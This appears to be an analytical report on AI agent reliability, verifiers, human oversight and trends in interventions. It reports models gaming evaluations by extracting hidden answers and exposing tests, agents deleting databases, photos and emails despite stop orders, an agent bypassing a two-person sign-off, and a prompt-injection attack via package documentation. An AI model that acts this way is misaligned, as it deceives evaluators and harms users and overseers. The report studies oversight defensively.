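Cutting the task more finely helps a lot when the verifier is good and hardly at all when it isn't. With very short parts, the agent repairs nearly every error that the verifier catches, so almost the only failures left are the ones it misses. Without false alarms, success then approaches

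$$2^{-(1-c)T/H}.$$

Catching half the errors therefore helps at most as much as doubling the agent's horizon. To reach 99% reliability on this task, the verifier would have to catch about 98.5% of the errors.

The verifier in this calculation doesn't have to be human. A test suite, a second model and a person each have their own $c$ and $f$, and a company can compare them on those values and on cost. A person's values have to be measured too. Sumner's translation passed Bun's test suite, but faults turned up later, so the suite's $c$ was below 1.

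The calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But retrying doesn't help with tasks that an agent fails every time. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results are mixed, one perfectly checked retry raises its overall success from 50% to 58%, instead of the 75% in the table. According to figures Zhao cites, all the runs of a task in METR's data as a whole had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retries will therefore often help less than the calculation suggests. The check is still useful, because the owner learns which parts need another model or a person.

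Two further conditions must hold. The first attempt must not have done lasting damage, since a retry cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. Someone also has to divide the task so that parts that are each correct also work together. This is often done by a person before the run starts, and *MatHarness* would count that work under $H_{\rm cap}$.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) is the most extreme demonstration of this approach. Language models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making an error. A model with a constant 1% chance of error per move would have practically no chance of finishing. The researchers made each move a separate small task, asked for it several times, and accepted an answer once it led by enough votes.

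Voting is powerful here because the errors shrink exponentially with the required lead. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and there are only two candidate answers. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes, the wrong one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99^k}.$$

The whole million-move solution is correct about 34% of the time with a lead of three votes and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The larger lead takes roughly one more vote per move.

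The method needs steps whose answers a program can compare with one another, although no verifier checked the moves against an answer key. Each move has one right answer, so correct votes are identical and easy to count. Two good database designs may have nothing in common, and a vote between them would show only which one the model tends to produce. The errors also have to be fairly independent, unlike the mistakes that models shared on exam questions. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, but the errors were varied enough for the right answer to win.

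METR would not call Meyerson and colleagues' task long. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and reserves the term "long" for work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. The result is strong evidence that length alone doesn't make human intervention necessary, but much weaker evidence that agents can do without it on work that nobody knows how to divide into steps.

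### Who decides that a run succeeded

Every calculation above assumes that somebody can tell success from failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different numbers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests.

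| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 h (95% interval 5 to 40 h) | 61% |
| Leave them out | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) | 92% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 h | At least 98% |

The last column applies Ord's formula to the estimates. METR considers none of the three horizons robust, and the choice between them affects the result more than several generations of models do. A buyer should usually use the first row, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers doesn't do the job. That row probably understates what the agent could do, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. The wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

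Cheating also weakens the case for automatic checks. In the calculation above, $c$ is a fixed property of the verifier, but an agent that exploits its verifier produces exactly the errors that the verifier misses. A test suite that caught 90% of honest mistakes might catch far fewer of these. The agent should at least have no access to the tests used to decide whether its work is finished.

### How long until 99%?

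If an agent fails at a constant rate, it needs a 50% horizon of $8/0.0145 \approx 550$ hours, or about fourteen working weeks, to succeed on 99% of eight-hour tasks. Reaching that from a 16-hour horizon takes 5.1 doublings. This would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, or about 36 months at the seven-month pace of 2019 to 2025.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, then starting from that figure, 550 hours is less than four doublings away.

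The figure is much lower for real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Applying Ord's formula to the middle of each range gives a horizon of roughly three to four hours in October and a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

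The table shows how many months it would take to reach 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks from each starting point, assuming either a constant failure rate or the flatter curve that Hamilton's analysis suggests.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Constant failure rate | Flatter curve ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 h | 4 months | 20 months | 37 months |
| 16 h | 7 months | 36 months | 64 months |
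| 40 h (press report on METR's update) | 3.6 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 4 h (OpenAI's research tasks) | 7.5 months | 53 months | 84 months |

The answers run from a little over a year to seven years. They depend about as much on the shape of the curve as on the pace, and even more on the choice between test tasks and real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the OpenAI data and similar data from Google, that the gap between test tasks and real work is widening. That is plausible, but the kind of work differs too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, so a single horizon for "research" hides large differences between tasks.

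The starting values are also uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months at the faster pace. When METR (2026) released the task suite behind that estimate, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

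The projection also holds only if the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same, but nobody has measured them. Rabanser and colleagues' flat reliability scores give some reason to doubt that they will. The pace could also speed up or slow down. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

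A company doesn't have to wait for all five doublings if it can check the work. By the formula for very short parts, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% on eight-hour tasks if a verifier caught about 97% of its errors and the agent could repair them. That may be achievable for some software, but it is much harder for work whose quality nobody can test automatically. In the November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. A horizon measured on software tasks can't be used to predict when that will change.

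## Checking that the human makes the result more reliable

Like any other verifier, a person who reviews an agent's work can lower the success rate as well as raise it. Whether the reviewer helps depends on how good the agent already is, how often the reviewer is wrong, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) works out when an agent does better by leaving a decision to a person. The agent is considering a single action but doesn't know exactly $U$, the action's value to the person. It can act straight away, do nothing (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows $U$, either allows the action or switches the agent off.

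An agent on its own would choose whichever of acting and doing nothing has the higher expected value, so it gets $\max(E[U],0)$. If it defers to a person who never errs, good actions go ahead and bad ones don't, so it gets $E[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

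Suppose an agent is deciding whether to merge two customer databases. The merge is worth +10 if the records match and −20 if they don't, and the agent estimates the chance of a match at 0.6. The expected value of merging is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the agent on its own would leave the databases alone and get 0. A perfect judge would allow the merge only if the records match, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

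Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to people who err at any rate, including different rates for good and bad actions. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is good, $g$ the gain if it is and $\ell$ the loss if it isn't. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the person blocks a good action and $\beta$ the chance that they allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

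$$V = p(1-\alpha)g - (1-p)\beta\ell.$$

If a person wrongly rejects 20% of good merges and wrongly approves 20% of bad ones, the proposed merge is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. That is less than a perfect judge would achieve, but more than zero. The table repeats the calculation for more reliable agents.

| Chance that the action is good | Agent alone | With a perfect judge | With a person who errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which the person does harm |
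|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

The same reviewer who improves the weakest agent's results makes the strongest agent's results worse. At a reliability of 0.99, nearly all the harm comes from the reviewer blocking good merges, because there are hardly any bad ones to stop. If agents improve and their reviewers don't, reviewing every action will eventually do more harm than good.

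Higher stakes can reverse this. If a bad merge meant a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, an agent that was right 99% of the time would do better to leave the databases alone than to merge them unchecked, but asking the same fallible person would be worth 3.9. So a company can't decide whether to keep a reviewer from the agent's success rate alone.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The agent's goal in the game is whatever the person wants. An agent with other goals might avoid asking even when asking would help the person.

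The agent also has to know how uncertain it is. If the database agent put the probability of a match at 0.99 when it was really 0.6, it would merge the records without asking and lose 2 on average, when it could have gained 3.2 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Knowing that it is uncertain isn't always enough, though. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

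Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that the person allows an action is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/s}},$$

where a larger $s$ means more mistakes. Someone who wrongly blocks a +10 merge 20% of the time would allow a −20 merge only about 6% of the time, so asking them would be worth 4.3 instead of 3.2. This is an optimistic assumption if serious cases are rare and look like all the others. Some people also can't judge at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

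The game has no penalty for asking, whereas a real question interrupts somebody. At 0.99, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so an interruption isn't worthwhile if it does more harm than that. In the game, the person is also the agent's only source of information about $U$. A real agent could compare a sample of the records first and might then not need to ask.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and decides for itself when to follow them. It concludes that designers should eventually aim for the second kind, because a robot with a perfect model of the person's preferences can always do better than a blindly obedient one.

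Milli and colleagues found that robots disobeyed too often when their models of a person left out something the person cared about. For example, if a self-driving car's model of its passenger included speed and comfort but not a fear of skidding, the car would treat an order to slow down in the snow as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to the person should therefore include extra factors rather than risk leaving one out.

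They also suggest treating an inclination to refuse a person's first order as a warning sign. A robot of the kind they study should nearly always obey that order, so if it is inclined to refuse, its model of the person is probably missing something. This check is useful, but the case for disobedience still depends on that model being nearly complete. For now, that favours deferring when the person has shown good judgement about the kind of decision at hand.

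### How people supervise agents

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is happening when it fails. The operator is therefore badly prepared for the rare and difficult cases that the system leaves to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

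In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop paying attention. But part of the rise in automatic approval probably comes from people changing a default setting that required them to approve everything. People who have used a tool 750 times are also a selected group, since those who disliked it have stopped using it. And an interruption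 rate doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments or whether the work improves afterwards.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests there is less human involvement on complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because these tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who allow agents more independence.

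All these figures measure only whether a person was involved, so someone who reads a command carefully before approving it counts the same as someone who approves it without reading it.

### People who approve almost everything

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention after many similar requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. They may be right to, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment to find out whether people were reading the prompts.

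The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

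Adding the testers to auto mode as second reviewers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. So the commands that auto mode missed were, if anything, harder than average for people too.

A poor reviewer can still be better than none. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that people block 3% of harmless commands, which is roughly the share of all prompts that users reject. By the formula above, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is worth having if a dangerous command does more than about 220 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. After 50 prompts, when the reviewer catches only 5%, the threshold is about 600 times. Deleting a company's main database could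 easily do that much harm, so people who click through prompts may still prevent some expected loss, though they are a bad choice when software could do the reviewing.

People probably do better on their own projects than they did in the experiment. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and they may not have known the code well enough to recognise an odd command. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, and its announcement omits the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks, which is needed to complete the calculation for the software.

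Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for independent confirmation. He is especially worried about hidden instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package's documentation tells the agent to fetch some files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. Each step looks routine, so he doubts that any automatic reviewer would stop the attack. A person who saw the same prompt would probably approve it too.

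Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance. So without automatic review, careful manual review often would not take its place.

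Cursor, another maker of coding agents, has adopted a similar design. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that a small model examines the riskier actions before they run. It can open the relevant files, since the safety of a command such as "run this script" depends on what the script contains. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent gets an explanation and can usually find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, but they don't establish that it keeps people safe, because Gomes and McPeak don't say how many harmful actions get through.

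Both companies have moved the person from approving everything to handling exceptions, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is some reason to think they would review high-stakes changes better than they answer permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections will be about taste, but people evidently do read the plans.

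### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues go beyond approval fatigue, starting their argument from how hard it is to oversee an agent. A user has to judge each action as an expert would, keep track of a plan that changes quickly, and do their own work at the same time. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

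People who hand over a task get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something looks wrong, the skills they need to check the agent. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers make this worse by designing agents around their performance instead of the user's attention.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve plans because the plans read smoothly. If developers train on those approvals as signs of success, the next agent will write more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and people will check them even less carefully. An agent might also learn which failures its users don't notice.

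The evidence for these steps is uneven. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits the claim about attention, but it happened within single sessions, and a break might have reversed it. To show that people lose skill, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months. For this claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They call the feedback loop "potential" and give no example of it happening. They argue well for measuring the effect but don't establish its size.

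They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They agree that better explanations and records of what the agent did would help, but note that tired people don't read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. They also reject the view that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because the training may depend on ratings from the same inattentive people.

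Their reply about better tools is convincing for tools that explain an action to the user. It is less convincing for tools that decide in the user's place, because with auto mode users don't have to stay alert through fifty routine commands. But auto mode also makes the remaining requests rarer, and Bainbridge argued that people handle rare cases badly. An experiment could settle this by planting dangerous commands among the few requests that automatic reviewers pass on to users.

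Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are easy to try. Reviewers can write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence them. The agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all for review. Employers can rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit when the work passes. Users may resist some of these changes, since there is early evidence that people like systems less when they discourage overreliance.

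### What a person can see, stop and undo

Even an alert expert can't help if they learn of a problem too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into twelve kinds. It also separates incidents in which the person took part in every step from those in which the agent took the lead. All twelve kinds occurred in both groups, but greater autonomy changed the form they took.

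A person's judgement can matter little when they can't see what an agent is doing or stop it in time. A user who had Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing, and it removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she ended the process from her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

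$\beta$ is close to 1 in all of these cases, however good the person's judgement. Even a reviewer who would have recognised the danger at once can't stop an action that the agent completes in nine seconds without asking permission.

An approval step doesn't guarantee that a person reviews what the agent does. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited elevated access from the engineer who assigned it to fix a fault. With that access, it made a change without the required sign-off from two people and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In other deployments, there was no checkpoint before the one action that mattered, or people had come to approve requests automatically.

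Cases like these led the researchers to conclude that how an agent is deployed matters as well as the model. In their simplest example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If the agent had only been allowed to report what it found, it would have produced a list. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, the Social Science Research Council's primer, Passi and Singh (2026) reached a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

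The incident study did not test the same model on the same task under different settings, so the conclusion comes from comparing incidents that also differed in other ways. The conclusion is still hard to dispute when it comes to stopping and undoing actions, because improving the model cannot restore a file deleted by a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A better model might make fewer such mistakes, but what a person can do about them still depends on the deployment.

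### Why incident records can't give failure rates

The 695 incidents can't show how often agents or their overseers fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and the databases contain neither number. Nobody knows how many runs took place. Ten reported incidents would be alarming for an agent that had run a thousand times but reassuring for one that had run ten million times.

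The count of failures is also incomplete and biased. Journalists report severe harm from consumer products more readily than a fault that a company fixes privately, and the databases rely heavily on English-language reporting. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had skipped and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the skipped records would include about 230 relevant cases.

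The most important gap in the databases for judging human oversight is the runs that people rescued. If someone stops an agent before it deletes anything, no harm occurs and usually nobody writes a report. The databases therefore record cases where oversight failed and almost none where it worked. A reader could easily conclude that human overseers are useless, even if they had prevented a hundred disasters for each one they missed.

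Comparisons within the records have similar problems. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. This fits the idea that autonomy leaves people less time, but the records span a decade and most of the autonomous agents come from its later years, so the researchers draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. The incidents are good evidence that each kind of failure can happen, which someone designing a deployment needs to know.

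### Earlier teams of people and machines

Research on joint decisions gives another reason not to assume that a person helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The table above shows the same pattern, in which a fallible person improves a weak agent's results and worsens a strong one's.

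The results carry over only partly to agents. In many of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made a single final decision, such as how to classify an image. The person usually had much the same information as the AI, whereas someone supervising an agent may know things it can't find out, such as which Maria the manager meant. The experiments also measured average performance, but a company might accept a slightly worse average if its overseers prevented one catastrophe a year.

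Chess shows how the value of human help can change as machines improve. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams with grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to how they worked with the computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

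The people on those teams mostly chose between moves that their programs had suggested, which this report calls a commitment intervention. Chess is therefore a fair precedent for choices whose merits a machine can calculate, but a poor one for much of what people do for agents. In chess, both players can see the whole board, nobody else has to consent to a move, and the rules define winning, so a program never needs its owner to clarify the goal.

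### Testing the overseer

An evaluator can test whether people improve a particular agent's results by running the same tasks with the agent alone, with a person added, with an automatic reviewer added, and with both added. Comparing the last two shows how much the person adds to the automatic reviewer, which may be as little as half a percentage point, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Real disasters are too rare to test the reviewer on, so some test cases have to be artificial. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *canaries*, which are known errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The share of canaries the reviewer misses is an estimate of $\beta$. To estimate $\alpha$, the evaluator can have an expert re-examine a sample of the actions that reviewers blocked and count how many were harmless. The company can then put both estimates into the formula to compare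 the reviewer with no review.

The canaries should be rare, because people who keep finding planted errors will start looking for them. They should appear both early and late in long sessions, because the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was more than three times as high in the first few prompts as it was after fifty prompts. Fifty canaries give a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a catch rate like theirs, which is enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to compare two careful reviewers.

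Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each decision while approving as much as before. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. The check can also mislead, because reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before they click.

The evaluator should score permission prompts separately from the other interventions in the log, because an employee might miss nearly every dangerous command and still be the only one who knows which customer a contract covers. In that case, the company could let software handle the permission prompts and keep the employee available to answer the agent's questions.

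## Judging how far better models and better tools will reduce interventions

An evaluator can work through a log to learn which interventions an agent needs today, but needs records of similar work over time to estimate how many it will need next year. Several such records exist, though they mostly count how often people stepped in. That count depends on how hard the tasks were and how closely people were watching, as well as on what the agents could do.

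### What changed in the AI Village

The AI Village has one of the longest public records. It began in April 2025 with four agents, and until that August any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers got agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The early agents were so bad at using a computer and deciding what to do that they needed viewers' help to get anywhere. The staff closed the chat once newer models could act alone. By mid-2026, more than 15 agents were running for 20 hours a week, and the staff sent perhaps one to four steering messages a week, or one for every 75 to 300 hours of agent time.

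| What people did | Kind | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Got agents unstuck on the computer | Salience, or work done for the agent | Gone |
| Suggested what to do next | Commitment | Gone |
| Explained something about the harness that the instructions had left out | Fact | Occasional |
| Pointed out that the agents had strayed far from the goal | Salience or fact | Occasional |
| Approved messages to strangers | Authority | Still required |

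This fits the expectation that better models will remove reminders and everyday decisions first. Most of the facts that staff still supply are ones they forgot to write down. A more capable agent could perhaps work out some of these by experimenting with the harness.

The count is low partly because the staff want to see what agents do alone. They often let agents that have misread a goal carry on to see how far they will drift, whereas a company with a deadline would step in. Approvals go through a separate tool, so the one to four messages apparently don't include them. Strangers also sometimes email the agents advice. Many of the goals, such as organising an event, have no agreed standard for success. The record is good evidence that agents can now keep going for a week with very little help, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

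Better models probably explain more of the change than better tools do. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference between a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in the ordinary Village harness and a second copy in a harness based on Claude Code. But this is only an impression, and nobody has run a 2026 model in the April 2025 harness.

### Interventions inside the AI companies

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the same people had been doing the same tasks, this would be strong evidence that they had to help less.

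But the two figures may not cover the same work. The success rate covers only the hardest of four difficulty levels, while the number of interventions appears to be an average over all sessions. Interventions on the hardest tasks could have stayed level while easier work needed fewer. Claude also judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded, so a change in its grading could be mistaken for a change in its performance. Sessions also have no fixed size, so the average would have fallen if staff had begun splitting their work into shorter sessions, even if they gave just as much help.

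How often people intervene depends on their trust in the agent as well as its ability. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns that users allowed Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more independence than people give them. If so, interventions could fall for a while even if models stopped improving. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so changes in who uses the product can easily hide changes in the agent.

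OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, of the tasks its researchers had completed successfully in the previous six months and that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, over half had involved at least one intervention. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) wrongly describes those hours as the time the agents took, which would make the agents look much slower and the tasks much smaller than they were.

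OpenAI's figure counts a task with one short reply the same as a task with twenty corrections. It combines six months into one period, so it shows no trend. A model judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones where people stepped in most. Some researchers will have stepped in when the agent would have managed alone. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but those successes include tasks where people stepped in, so the rise doesn't show that agents needed less help.

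Anthropic published a study of its workforce in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports instead that 80% of session delays come from waiting for people, which could be true even if the agents were busy most of the time.

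Even the first version wouldn't show that agents need more help than before. If an agent works for an hour, asks a question and waits an hour for the reply, it spends half its time waiting. If a new model does the same work in 15 minutes, but still asks one question and waits an hour, it spends 80% of its time waiting. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process makes the slower parts the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

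### Why the counts can move in different directions

Let a company run $n_k$ tasks of kind $k$, each with $i_k$ interventions and $h_k$ hours of agent work. The total number of interventions is

$$I = \sum_k n_k i_k,$$

the average per task is $I/\sum_k n_k$, and the average per hour of agent work is $I/\sum_k n_k h_k$. In the example below, a new model halves the number of interventions on both small and large tasks, and the company responds by giving its agents many more large ones.

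| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks (half an hour of agent work) | 90, with 1 intervention each | 100, with 0.5 each |
| Large tasks (4 hours of agent work) | 10, with 8 interventions each | 100, with 4 each |
| Average per task | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| Average per hour of agent work | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 170 | 450 |

The agent needs half as much help with any given task, yet the average number of interventions per task rises by a third and the total more than doubles. If the new model also worked twice as fast, the average per hour would be 2.0 again and would not show the improvement.

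Which count to use depends on the decision. Comparing interventions on the same kind of task shows whether an agent has become less dependent on people. A company needs the total to decide how many people to employ. The average number per agent per hour limits how many agents one person can look after. If each agent needs one five-minute intervention per hour, one person can help at most twelve agents, and fewer in practice because some requests will overlap.

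The volume of agent work is growing quickly. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's stock market filing, that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Its staff can't have stepped in 250 times as often, so interventions per dollar of use must have fallen steeply. That fall doesn't show that the agents needed less help, because it would also have happened if people had run out of time to give it.

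The total effort people spend on agents can also rise while each agent needs less of it. According to Business Today's report on Anthropic's workforce study, work on setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A log of interventions would miss some of that work, because giving instructions doesn't count as an intervention.

### Reasons to expect a large reduction

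The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on AI that does AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers expect this trend to lead to fully automated research, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, supports the first view with evidence that agents can do longer pieces of work alone. Besides METR's time horizons, it cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale. To do this, an agent has to be able to fix broken installations without asking for help. But it can see from the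 published paper what the result should look like, which it can't do in original research.

Agents also seem to be answering questions that people used to answer. At OpenAI, researchers now write fewer posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance has dropped at the office hours that several teams set up for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say coding agents have become good at this kind of troubleshooting. Much of what the support teams supplied was presumably in records that an agent can read, so one would expect tools to remove these fact interventions.

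Sumner's translation of Bun is one of the clearest examples of a long project done with little supervision. He launched about one workflow for every 10,700 lines of code. No team of human programmers could have finished the job in eleven days, even under close supervision. He still had to notice the clashing commands, decide how to check the work and write each workflow.

The project was also unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had a large test suite, so an agent could test its code without asking anybody. As Bun's creator, Sumner knew what to look for. A company that hasn't yet decided what its new product should do has neither advantage. The translation is therefore good evidence about projects with a complete specification and good tests, but much weaker evidence about large projects in general.

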